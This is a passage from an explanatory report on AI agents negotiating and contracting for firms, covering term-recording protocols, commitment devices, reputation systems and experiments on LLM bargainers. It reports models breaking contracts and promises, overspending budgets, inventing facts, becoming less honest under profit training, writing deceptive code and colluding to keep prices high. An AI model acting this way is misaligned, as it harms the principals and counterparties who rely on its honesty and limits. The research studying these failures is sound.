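- At level 4, the file links to services such as dispute resolution and escrow, and the supplier can restrict access to confidential terms.

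The hash is most useful just before payment. The supplier's agent sends it with the price. The purchasing agent downloads the terms, calculates their hash and stops if the two hashes don't match. If they match, it saves a copy of the terms, pays and receives a receipt with the same hash. This prevents the supplier from changing the terms between the agent's first reading and its payment. It also requires the supplier to serve exactly the same file every time.

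LCP doesn't prescribe the terms. The supplier's file could include one of ELI's options for unexpected outcomes, which would give two strangers some of the benefits of a framework agreement. But the supplier would choose the option and would presumably pick one that favours sellers, so the purchasing agent would need instructions on which terms it may accept. LCP's documentation includes a "buyer policy" in which the principal can give these instructions.

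A record of the terms also settles only part of a dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, from the protocol's stewards, states that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only helps to prove what the agreement was. Quicklizard's *The Legal Context Protocol*, by a company that sells pricing software, points out that the hash covers the terms document but not a price that changes from hour to hour. For the hinge order, AP2's signed checkout could fill that gap by recording the price and quantity. The two records would prove that the agent ordered 200,000 hinges under a particular set of terms, but not that anyone at the furniture maker wanted them.

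### Does fetching the terms amount to consent?

Downloading a supplier's terms can't by itself bind the principal. A purchasing agent that compares ten suppliers may download ten sets of terms, and it would be absurd if this committed the furniture maker to all of them. *Level 1* of the Legal Context Protocol's pre-launch draft treats the agent as consenting only if it finds the terms and then proceeds with the transaction. Downloading the terms is at most evidence that the furniture maker had notice of them.

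It is harder to say whether proceeding is enough. Level 1 resembles what US lawyers call browsewrap, in which a website links to its terms and treats continued use as acceptance. Browsewrap is weaker than clickwrap, in which the user has to click a button marked "I agree". US courts have been cautious about browsewrap and usually ask whether the user knew of the terms or had clear notice of them.

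In a related case, *Register.com v Verio* (2004), Verio used software to query Register.com's database of website owners every day, and each answer came with terms that restricted the use of the data. A US appeals court held Verio to those terms because Verio, which admitted knowing them, kept taking the data. An AI agent's principal, by contrast, may never have heard of the supplier, let alone read its terms.

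UETA partly supports the supplier, because two programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the resulting terms. But it doesn't follow that every clause in a linked file is part of that contract. The furniture maker might accept that it bought 20,000 hinges while denying that it agreed to litigate in Hanoi. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, which predates the launch, there is no binding authority on whether an agent's transaction at level 1 commits its principal to the terms.

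The supplier's case seems strongest if its log shows that the agent downloaded the terms and then ordered. A court that regards the agent as a tool could reasonably treat the download as the furniture maker's own, just as it would if an employee had opened the file without reading it. The case is weaker if the agent ordered without downloading the terms. Terms at a fixed address are easy to find only for software that knows where to look, and nothing requires a buyer's agent to support LCP. The supplier could avoid the problem by having its agent send the terms with the quote.

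A level 3 signature is better evidence because it connects a key to a specific version of the terms at a recorded time, but it doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to accept them. If the furniture maker's policy allows arbitration in Singapore and its agent signs terms that require a court in Hanoi, the company is in much the same position as with the 200,000 hinges. The signature counts as the company's own act, and its best argument for withdrawing may be that the supplier had seen the policy.

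## What makes an agent's promise credible?

Even when an agent's order legally binds the furniture maker, it can refuse to pay, and the supplier can ship scrap metal. Since a lawsuit abroad is often not worth its cost, the firms need another reason to trust each other's promises. A commitment device provides one by making a promise impossible or costly to break. Chan and colleagues give escrow and legal contracts as examples.

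### A deal as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the furniture maker sends the money and the supplier sends the hinges at the same time, so each has to act before it can see what the other has sent. Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, the first number is the furniture maker's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

| | Supplier ships good hinges | Supplier ships scrap |
|---|---|---|
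| Furniture maker pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Furniture maker doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier is honest, the furniture maker gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If the supplier cheats, the furniture maker gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. Cheating is better for the furniture maker either way, and the same is true for the supplier, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3. Promising to be honest doesn't help, because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. In most real deals one firm moves first, but a supplier that doesn't expect to be paid still won't ship.

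A commitment from only one firm doesn't help, since the other can then cheat safely. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments, in which each side commits to cooperate if the other does too, can work.

Language models often break promises that nobody enforces. The experiment closest to the hinge order is in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026). Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) carried out 180 catering contracts as customer or supplier, with instructions to maximise their own gains. The other side was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods.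 The models didn't cheat less when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

Telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the models also earned less. The furniture maker could make its agent more reliable by adding either sentence to its instructions. But the supplier can't see those instructions, and the furniture maker would earn more by leaving the sentence out.

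A model's record in one setting is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents publicly announced their moves before making them. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, which led to lasting differences in payoffs. Some broken announcements did no harm. For example, Llama 4 Maverick often announced that it would order an expensive meal on a shared bill and then ordered a cheap one.

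### Repeat business

Cheating costs more if the firms expect to trade again. Suppose each firm is honest until the other cheats and then cheats in every later deal. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point from the next deal. It is lower if the next deal is far off or may never happen. A firm that stays honest gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

A firm that cheats now gets 5 once and 1 in every later deal:

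5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that honesty pays at least as well if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

A 50% chance of another deal after each one is enough if the firms don't mind waiting for their money and the deals are of similar size. If one order is ten times as large as usual, a firm that cheats on it gains 20 points and loses 2 in each later deal, so δ has to be at least 0.91. A firm could behave well on small orders and cheat on a big one. The firms also have to be unsure which deal will be their last, because neither has a reason to be honest in a deal it knows is the last, and this weakens every deal before it.

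In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested repetition and other remedies on six language models, all older than today's best. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is also 0.5. When a game was played only once, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. With a different set-up, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, in a prisoner's dilemma, each of twelve models either cooperated far more than people do or never cooperated.

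In CoopEval, models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without repetition, and 59% when they had an 80% chance of another round against the same partner. Repetition could have helped even more, since 80% is well above the threshold.

### Reputation among strangers

The furniture maker may never buy from this supplier again, but the supplier will want other customers. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that a trader's reputation can replace repeat business if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. In the paper's simplest version, a trader who cheats is cheated by the next honest trader they meet, and must accept this once to regain good standing. With the payoffs above, the cheat gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next deal, getting 0 instead of 3. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if δ is at least 2/3.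 This threshold is higher than 0.5 because the punishment lasts for only one deal.

The difficulty is keeping everyone informed. In the paper's main model, a judge does this with much less information. Each deal goes as follows:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders make their deal, and each is honest or cheats.
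3. A trader who was cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if they made the enquiry in step 1.
4. If one trader was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards damages to the honest one.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay, because the judge has no power to force them.
6. The judge records any unpaid award and reveals it to anyone who asks about that trader later.

Traders with an unpaid judgment against them can expect their next partners to cheat them, so they have a reason to pay. Ignoring the fees, the damages must be at least 2 points to remove the gain from cheating. If δ is 0.8, refusing to pay loses a trader 2 points in each later deal, which is worth 8 points today, so any award between 2 and 8 works. Step 3 gives traders a reason to make enquiries, and the record would be useless if they didn't. The fees pay the judge. Milgrom and colleagues consider a corrupt judge who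 threatens to ruin honest traders' reputations unless they pay bribes, and find that the system can survive some such threats.

The medieval fairs of Champagne inspired the model. However, *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) concludes that public institutions enforced contracts there, so the fairs don't prove that the model works.

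A marketplace could easily run this system for AI agents, since checking a list of unpaid awards takes a fraction of a second. Ordinary software should probably do the check, because language models seem to use reputations poorly. When Tewolde and colleagues gave the models a new partner each round along with that partner's record, the models achieved 32% of the possible gain. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners, which in theory helps tell justified punishment from cheating, lowered this to 23%. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

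A reputation is also worth little if its owner can abandon it by creating a new key or registering a new company. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members can change identity at will. Cooperation survives there if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a reputation. The paper also proves that, if members occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement in the model can sustain much more cooperation.

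For example, suppose a new supplier loses 6,000 euros in total because it has to accept small orders and late payment at first. A supplier that could gain 6,000 euros by cheating once would then gain nothing overall if it had to start again under a new name. But honest newcomers lose the same amount. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the model, lists two alternatives. One is to charge for identities, which excludes firms that can't afford the fee. The other is to make traders commit to an identity, for example by giving each company one free identifier that it can't replace. A marketplace could do this by tying reputations to company credentials instead of agents' keys.

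### Deposits and escrow

A firm with no reputation can put up money instead. Suppose the supplier could save 6,000 euros by using cheaper steel than the order requires, and the furniture maker's tests would detect this with a probability of 0.6. The supplier pays a deposit that it forfeits if the tests catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

0.6 × deposit ≥ 6,000 euros

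deposit ≥ gain from cheating ÷ probability of detection = 6,000 ÷ 0.6 = 10,000 euros

The formula assumes that the supplier keeps its 6,000-euro saving even if it is caught. If it also has to repay the saving, a deposit of 4,000 euros is enough. The formula also assumes that the tests never fail good hinges. If they do so 10% of the time, honesty reduces the chance of losing the deposit by only 50 percentage points, so the deposit must rise to 12,000 euros. An honest supplier then loses 1,200 euros per order on average, which it will probably add to its price.

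Deposits work badly when cheating is hard to detect. If the chance of detection is only 0.1, the supplier would have to put up 60,000 euros for a 40,000-euro order. Better inspection is then more useful than a larger deposit, especially for small suppliers with little spare cash. The furniture maker shouldn't both judge the hinges and receive the forfeited money, since it could profit by rejecting good ones.

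Escrow deals with the buyer's temptation to withhold payment. If the furniture maker puts 40,000 euros into escrow before the supplier cuts any steel, the maker can't keep the money after receiving the hinges, the way GPT-5.6 Sol kept its final payments. The supplier can't take the money early either. But someone still has to decide whether the supplier has met the conditions for release.

A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and transfer money, can make that decision automatically. The purchasing agent could deploy one that pays the supplier on proof of shipment and otherwise returns the money after 1 March. The supplier's agent can read the code and check that the money is there. But many computers run the program independently and have to get the same result, so it can use only data already on the blockchain. It can check a signature, a date or a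 balance, but not the contents of a crate. Chan and colleagues conclude that smart contracts can't be used where there is no reliable digital connection to the facts an agreement depends on.

A carrier, for example, can supply that connection by signing a record of the handover, or an inspector can sign a report on the screw holes. The smart contract then acts on the record or report, whether or not it is true. A letter of credit has the same weakness, but it works more slowly, which leaves some time to stop a fraud.

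### Contracts between learning agents

Deposits and fines work by changing the payoffs. Suppose both firms agree that a firm that cheats an honest partner automatically pays that partner 2.5 points. Cheating an honest partner then yields 2.5 points instead of 5, less than the 3 for honesty. Being honest with a cheat yields 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 for cheating back. Honesty is now the better choice whatever the other firm does, and this holds for any payment above 2 points.

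*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) applies this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes payments that depend on the agents' later actions, and the others can only accept or reject the offer. This avoids lengthy bargaining but can let the proposer take most of the gain.

In CoopEval, the language models wrote such contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winner. The study also tested mediators, programs that the models could delegate their moves to. A mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect if only one does. A marketplace could act as the mediator.

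| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with their own and their past partners' records | 23% |
| New partners, with their own records only | 32% |
| Same partner, repeated | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract with automatic payments | 80% |

These are averages over all pairings of models, including weak ones. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned more, cooperation rose to almost 100% under repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% with no arrangement. In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, except possibly reputation without past partners' records, for which the result is weaker. The large differences between arrangements therefore come mostly from how well the models handle each one.

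The form of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play a board game against copies of themselves. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour, and on some boards neither player can reach the goal without the other's chips. Without a contract, players could promise to cover each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

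On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract that a program enforced, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another AI model interpreted during the game. The ordinary-language contracts promised about as much help as the coded ones, but after signing them the players made fewer of the additional trades they still needed. They often refused a trade, saying the contract already covered it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents rely too heavily on vague agreements than it is about how well an AI judge enforces them. The evidence is also limited because most models played each board only once with each type of contract.

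### Agents that read each other's code

A firm could also make its promise credible by showing the other firm the program that will carry it out. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses a move. A very simple one is enough for cooperation:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
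```

If both firms submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If the furniture maker submits any other program, the supplier's program defects, and the furniture maker gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The program is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable in the other program's code makes it defect, even if the two programs behave identically. Firms with different software developers would never have matching code by chance, so they would have to adopt the same published program, which amounts to agreeing on a standard.

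A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in 2014. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version called DupocBot, which searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its proof system proves only true statements.

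Two such programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of X, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X, so the proof exists and both programs find it. Unlike matching code, this method also works between programs written differently, as long as the necessary proofs are short enough to find.

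*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that no general method can verify what every possible program will do. Language models make this much harder in practice, because nobody knows how to prove from a model's billions of parameters that it will pay for the hinges. The furniture maker also won't want to publish its agent's instructions, which may include the highest price it would pay. Even if it did, the supplier would need evidence that an agent with those instructions was handling the order.

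One way around this is for the model to write a short program that both sides can read and that then controls the payment. The other side's model can read the program without proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models do this by having them predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after all the names in the code were scrambled.

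An agent's promise can be credible even if the other agent sometimes misreads its program. Suppose the supplier's agent judges the furniture maker's program correctly with probability q, and cooperates only if it expects cooperation. The furniture maker then gets 3q on average from an honest program and 5(1 − q) + q from a cheating one. The honest program does at least as well if q is at least 5/7, or about 71%. This assumes that the supplier's agent is equally likely to misjudge honest and cheating programs, but a dishonest firm would try to write code that looks honest.

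Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs against each other over ten rounds of revision. The copies told to deceive included misleading code, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first round. Later, the models mostly revised their programs in response to what had happened in earlier rounds.

Partial information about the other agent may also help. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. Firms could therefore gain something by disclosing only the part of an agent that controls payment and keeping its bargaining strategy secret.

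### Threats, races and mistakes

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose a hinge costs the supplier 1.80 euros to make and is worth 2.25 euros to the furniture maker. At 2 euros each, the supplier earns 4,000 euros on an order of 20,000. Its agent then deploys a smart contract that destroys a 10,000-euro deposit if it sells for less than 2.20 euros. Selling at 2 euros would now lose the supplier 6,000 euros, so its refusal to lower the price is credible. The furniture maker still gains 1,000 euros by paying 2.20 euros, so its best choice is to accept that price.

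The furniture maker's agent can use the same tactic by binding itself to pay no more than 1.85 euros. If both agents commit before seeing the other's commitment, they make no deal and lose a joint gain of 9,000 euros. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Each side wants to commit before the other does, so both have a reason to act early, when they know least about each other. Agents that can bind themselves within milliseconds leave people little time to intervene.

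A marketplace could reduce this problem by recognising a commitment only if the other side accepts it. The supplier would accept the furniture maker's promise to pay, but the furniture maker would reject the supplier's threat. The marketplace couldn't stop an agent from binding itself elsewhere, though it could exclude firms whose agents do.

Agents can also bind their principals to mistakes. If the purchasing agent mistakenly orders 200,000 hinges and puts 400,000 euros into a smart contract, German law may allow the furniture maker to cancel, but the program will still pay out. The furniture maker then has to recover the money from Vietnam. A cap on each commitment and a short cancellation period would limit the damage, but a buyer could also use that period to back out of a deal it merely regrets. The firms could allow cancellation only for orders above an agreed size, where a mistake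 would be most expensive.

By contrast, a commitment that consists only of how the agent behaves may not bind the company at all. Chan and colleagues note that a user could shut such an agent down. They also warn that better cooperation between agents can harm outsiders. For example, several hinge suppliers' agents could use the same devices to keep their prices high, and the furniture maker would pay more.

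### Making failed negotiations less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy for clashes. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the principals can be sure of this without predicting how their agents will bargain.

Suppose the selling agent can insist on 2.20 euros or give way, and the purchasing agent can insist on 1.85 or give way. If both insist, there is normally no deal. The firms agree in advance to trade at 2 euros if this happens, but instruct their agents to bargain as if there would be no deal. Nothing changes when at least one agent gives way. When both insist, the supplier now gains 4,000 euros and the furniture maker 5,000, instead of nothing. If this happens in 20% of negotiations, the agreement is worth 800 euros per negotiation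 to the supplier and 1,000 to the furniture maker. Both firms can see that they can't lose from the agreement, even if they don't know how often both agents will insist.

This depends on the agents bargaining as they would have before. An agent that took the 2-euro fallback into account would always insist, because insisting against a stubborn opponent would now pay better than giving way. The supplier might then be worse off than before if its agent would usually have won 2.20 euros. A language model that knows about the fallback probably can't reliably ignore it, so the firms might have to hide it from their agents. Each firm also has to verify the other's instructions, which is the same problem as reading its code.

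The firms have to agree on the fallback too. Prices of 1.90 and 2.10 euros are also better for both firms than no deal, so they could start a new dispute over which price to choose. Even if they agree on a fallback, it doesn't protect either side from threats in general. If the selling agent commits to 2.20 euros and the purchasing agent gives way, the furniture maker still pays 2.20.

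## How do AI agents behave when they bargain with each other?

Escrow and fallback prices protect a firm only if its agent looks after the firm's money while bargaining, and language models don't always do that. Since 2025, researchers have let them bargain with each other in simulated shops and supply chains, and in office markets for real belongings. Some agents went over budget, revealed their price limits, accepted the first offer, invented facts or got worse prices from stronger models. A shared rule could prevent some of these failures, but preventing others would take a better agent.

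Most of the evidence comes from five experiments. The closest to the hinge order is *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buying agents a budget and had them haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. For *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Microsoft built a simulated market where customers' agents look for a restaurant or contractor and order from that business's agent.

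*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. Its first results covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the later journal version covered more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings of 69 employees, who couldn't step in once trading had begun.

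| Experiment | Models | Task | Size | What the design can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Agree on a price | 250 negotiations for each pairing of models | How agents behave with carefully written instructions |
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Find a business and order | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, five runs | Whether agents would learn from past deals |
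| Vaccaro and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Sell a chair, agree on a lease or a job | About 120,000 negotiations at first | Whether other models respond the same way |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Trade used goods | 782 deals in four runs, 186 of them real | What happens among hostile strangers |
| Liang and Xu | Nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | Agree on quantity and payment | 9,840 negotiations | How agents cope when nobody gives them the profit formulas |

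Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while game theory predicts 1.25. In the model, each round of delay shrinks the gain, so the slower bargaining reduced it by 21% to 34%. That loss is mostly theoretical for the hinge order, because a round between two programs takes seconds.

### Going over the limit

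Zhu and colleagues told buying agents to accept a deal only if it was within budget, but the agents went over budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives the example of an agent that had $500 for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. Selling agents sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases.

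However, no model overspent when its budget covered the full retail price. One of the five budget levels was 20% below the seller's cost, so no deal could satisfy both sides. The overall percentages therefore depend on how often the experiment gave agents such a low budget, and a company that sets a generous limit should see fewer violations.

Newer models do better on a related test. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest of three model tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the flagship models never did. But companies may prefer cheap models for large numbers of small orders, and at a rate of 0.6%, 10,000 deals would include 60 that lose money for one side. An agent that trades all day needs reliability, which Reid and colleagues distinguish from capability as the ability to succeed consistently over repeated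 trials.

A spending limit that the counterparty checks would help here, whatever model the buyer uses. If the supplier's software checks each order against the mandate before accepting it, it will reject an order for 50,000 euros when the limit is 45,000. The furniture maker's own payment system could also refuse to send the money, but by then the agent may already have bound the company. A cooling-off period is more burdensome, because the supplier has to wait before it can rely on any order, including the correct ones.

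The same check doesn't catch a bad deal within the limit. If hinges cost 1.80 euros to make and the selling agent agrees to 1.70, the supplier loses 2,000 euros on an order that the buyer is authorised to place. The supplier won't want to show the buyer its costs, so its own software has to check each price before signing, which requires no shared rule. Liang and Xu recommend such automatic profit checks for weaker models.

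### Giving away private limits

Zhu and colleagues also instructed buying agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary. Many revealed it when the seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then steered the price towards that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers paid it without objecting. In the hinge order, revealing the 45,000-euro limit could cost the furniture maker up to 5,000 euros. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't overpay in this way.

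A large budget may weaken an agent's bargaining even when the agent keeps the budget secret. Buyers with the largest budgets got an average discount almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest. Part of this gap arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could.

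One item in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a set of tests of agents' loyalty, tests whether an agent keeps a secret when asked about it directly. The agent is selling a car for $15,000 and must not reveal that its owner would take $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would accept. The agent can keep the secret honestly by declining to answer, or dishonestly by naming a false minimum.

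Even an agent that never mentions its limit can reveal it through its offers. Suppose the purchasing agent offers 1.80 euros, then 2.00, 2.10 and 2.15. Each step is half as large as the one before, which suggests a limit of about 2.20. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that response times and the speed of convergence are informative too. It proposes adding carefully measured randomness to the agent's behaviour. This reduced the accuracy of an adversary's guesses by 43–50%, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

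A rule against asking for the other side's limit, or using it, would be very hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from an offer of 2.25 euros whether the supplier guessed the limit, knew it or just wanted that price. The furniture maker could protect itself better by giving its agent a target of 2 euros and keeping the real limit in separate software that approves or refuses anything higher. An agent that doesn't know the limit can't reveal it, or bargain less hard because the limit is high.

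Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. To avoid this, both agents could privately send their limits to a shared, neutral program that reports only whether a deal is possible. It would report that one is possible if, for example, the buyer would pay up to 2.25 euros and the seller would accept 1.80. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tests trading agents with very little information, with this sort of intermediate disclosure, and with full information.

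A firm could still cheat the program. If the supplier reports a false minimum of 2.20 euros and the answer is yes, the supplier learns that it can insist on 2.20. If the answer is no, the firms may give up a deal that would have suited both, so lying carries some risk. A marketplace could increase that risk by allowing only one query per negotiation.

### Taking the first offer

When three businesses competed in Bansal and colleagues' market, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and most models almost never chose the third. Every model tested, including the strongest, favored the first proposal. If purchasing agents behave like this, a supplier that quotes 2.10 euros per unit within a second could beat one that quotes 1.95 a minute later, and the furniture maker would pay an extra 3,000 euros.

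Choosing the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer, so a preference for speed doesn't prove that customers lose out. Adding more businesses had a more worrying effect. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result.

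Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but its results didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context window and produce poor early offers, which the agent then accepts.

Later models seem to cope better with a crowded market. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the average negotiation quality score fell from 36.4 to 30.7 when more buyers or sellers joined. The drop was only 1.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score doesn't measure the preference for first offers separately, so these models may still have it in a milder form.

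The furniture maker can deal with this failure without anyone else's agreement. Ordinary software can hold incoming quotes until three have arrived or an hour has passed, then show them to the agent together in random order. A shared rule isn't needed here, because deals between strangers don't fail without one. A marketplace might still want to release all quotes at once, because sellers would otherwise spend money on answering faster instead of on better hinges. A cooling-off period would let the buyer switch to a later, cheaper quote, but no supplier could be sure of a sale until the period ended.

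### Saying things that aren't true

Anthropic's agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. During the negotiation, one agent apologised for a late reply because "life got busy with moving into my new place". The agent made this up, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention was harmless, but an agent could also make up a fact that matters to a deal, such as the grade of steel being sold.

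Competition may make bargaining agents less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had agents bargain when each side knew only part of the facts, and an AI judge with complete information rated their honesty and how easily they believed false claims. Training an agent to get better prices made it better at bargaining but less honest. Training both sides together didn't correct this, and it led to aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents achieved. A supplier that trains its selling agent for profit could therefore make it dishonest without intending to. The evidence depends on the AI judge's ratings, which may contain errors.

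Requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would have a limited effect. It would have exposed the story about moving house, and some principals do want to hide their agents, such as the owner in the car-sale test, who forbids the agent to mention that it is an AI. But once both firms know that they are dealing with software, the furniture maker learns nothing about the hinges from disclosure.

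Under a more useful rule, claims about the goods would count only if they appeared in the signed order. The supplier's agent could write anything it liked in the conversation, but the steel grade, screw-hole pattern and stock level would have to be in fields that the supplier signs. The buyer would then have proof of what the supplier claimed, which would make a false statement riskier for the supplier.

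Such a rule would work for facts that someone can later check, but not for bluffing. "I can't go below 2.20 euros" is false if the supplier would accept 1.80, but the buyer will probably never find out. The firms may also disagree on whether bluffing is wrong, and a minimal set of rules need not settle that question.

### Losing to a stronger model

Anthropic ran its market four times and gave some employees the smaller Haiku model in two of the runs. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

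The employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A company that makes thousands of small purchases could miss a similar disadvantage for years unless someone compares the prices it pays with market prices.

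Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with weak models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weak models received 7% to 14% less, than when DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed, and the average payment was about $1.4 million. The most expensive items therefore dominate the percentages, which may not apply to much cheaper goods.

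A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), larger models bargained better within Google's Gemini series, but not consistently across all the models. Liang and Xu likewise found that capability helps within one developer's range. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Between developers, which models were paired mattered more than how they ranked in capability. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other developers' flagships, while Gemini kept 48%.

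If the same shares applied to the hinge order, with its joint gain of 9,000 euros, a seller that kept 27% would charge about 1.92 euros a hinge, and one that kept 48% would charge about 2.02. The supplier's choice of model would then be worth 1,890 euros on this order.

It is less clear whether good instructions can make up for a weaker model. In Anthropic's first market, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what they sold or what they paid. The model again mattered more than the instructions in *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which Claude agents traded employees' books.

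Instructions affected the results of the MIT-led competition even though every agent used the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they made. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the instructions stated how much each side lost through delay, and these figures accounted for 90% of the explained differences in how the agents split the gain.

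Numbers in the instructions may affect bargaining more than tone does. A company could exploit this by telling its agent that the company can wait longer than it really can. However, Liang and Xu's agents all knew both sides' figures, whereas a real supplier would have to rely on the purchasing agent's claim about how long the furniture maker can wait.

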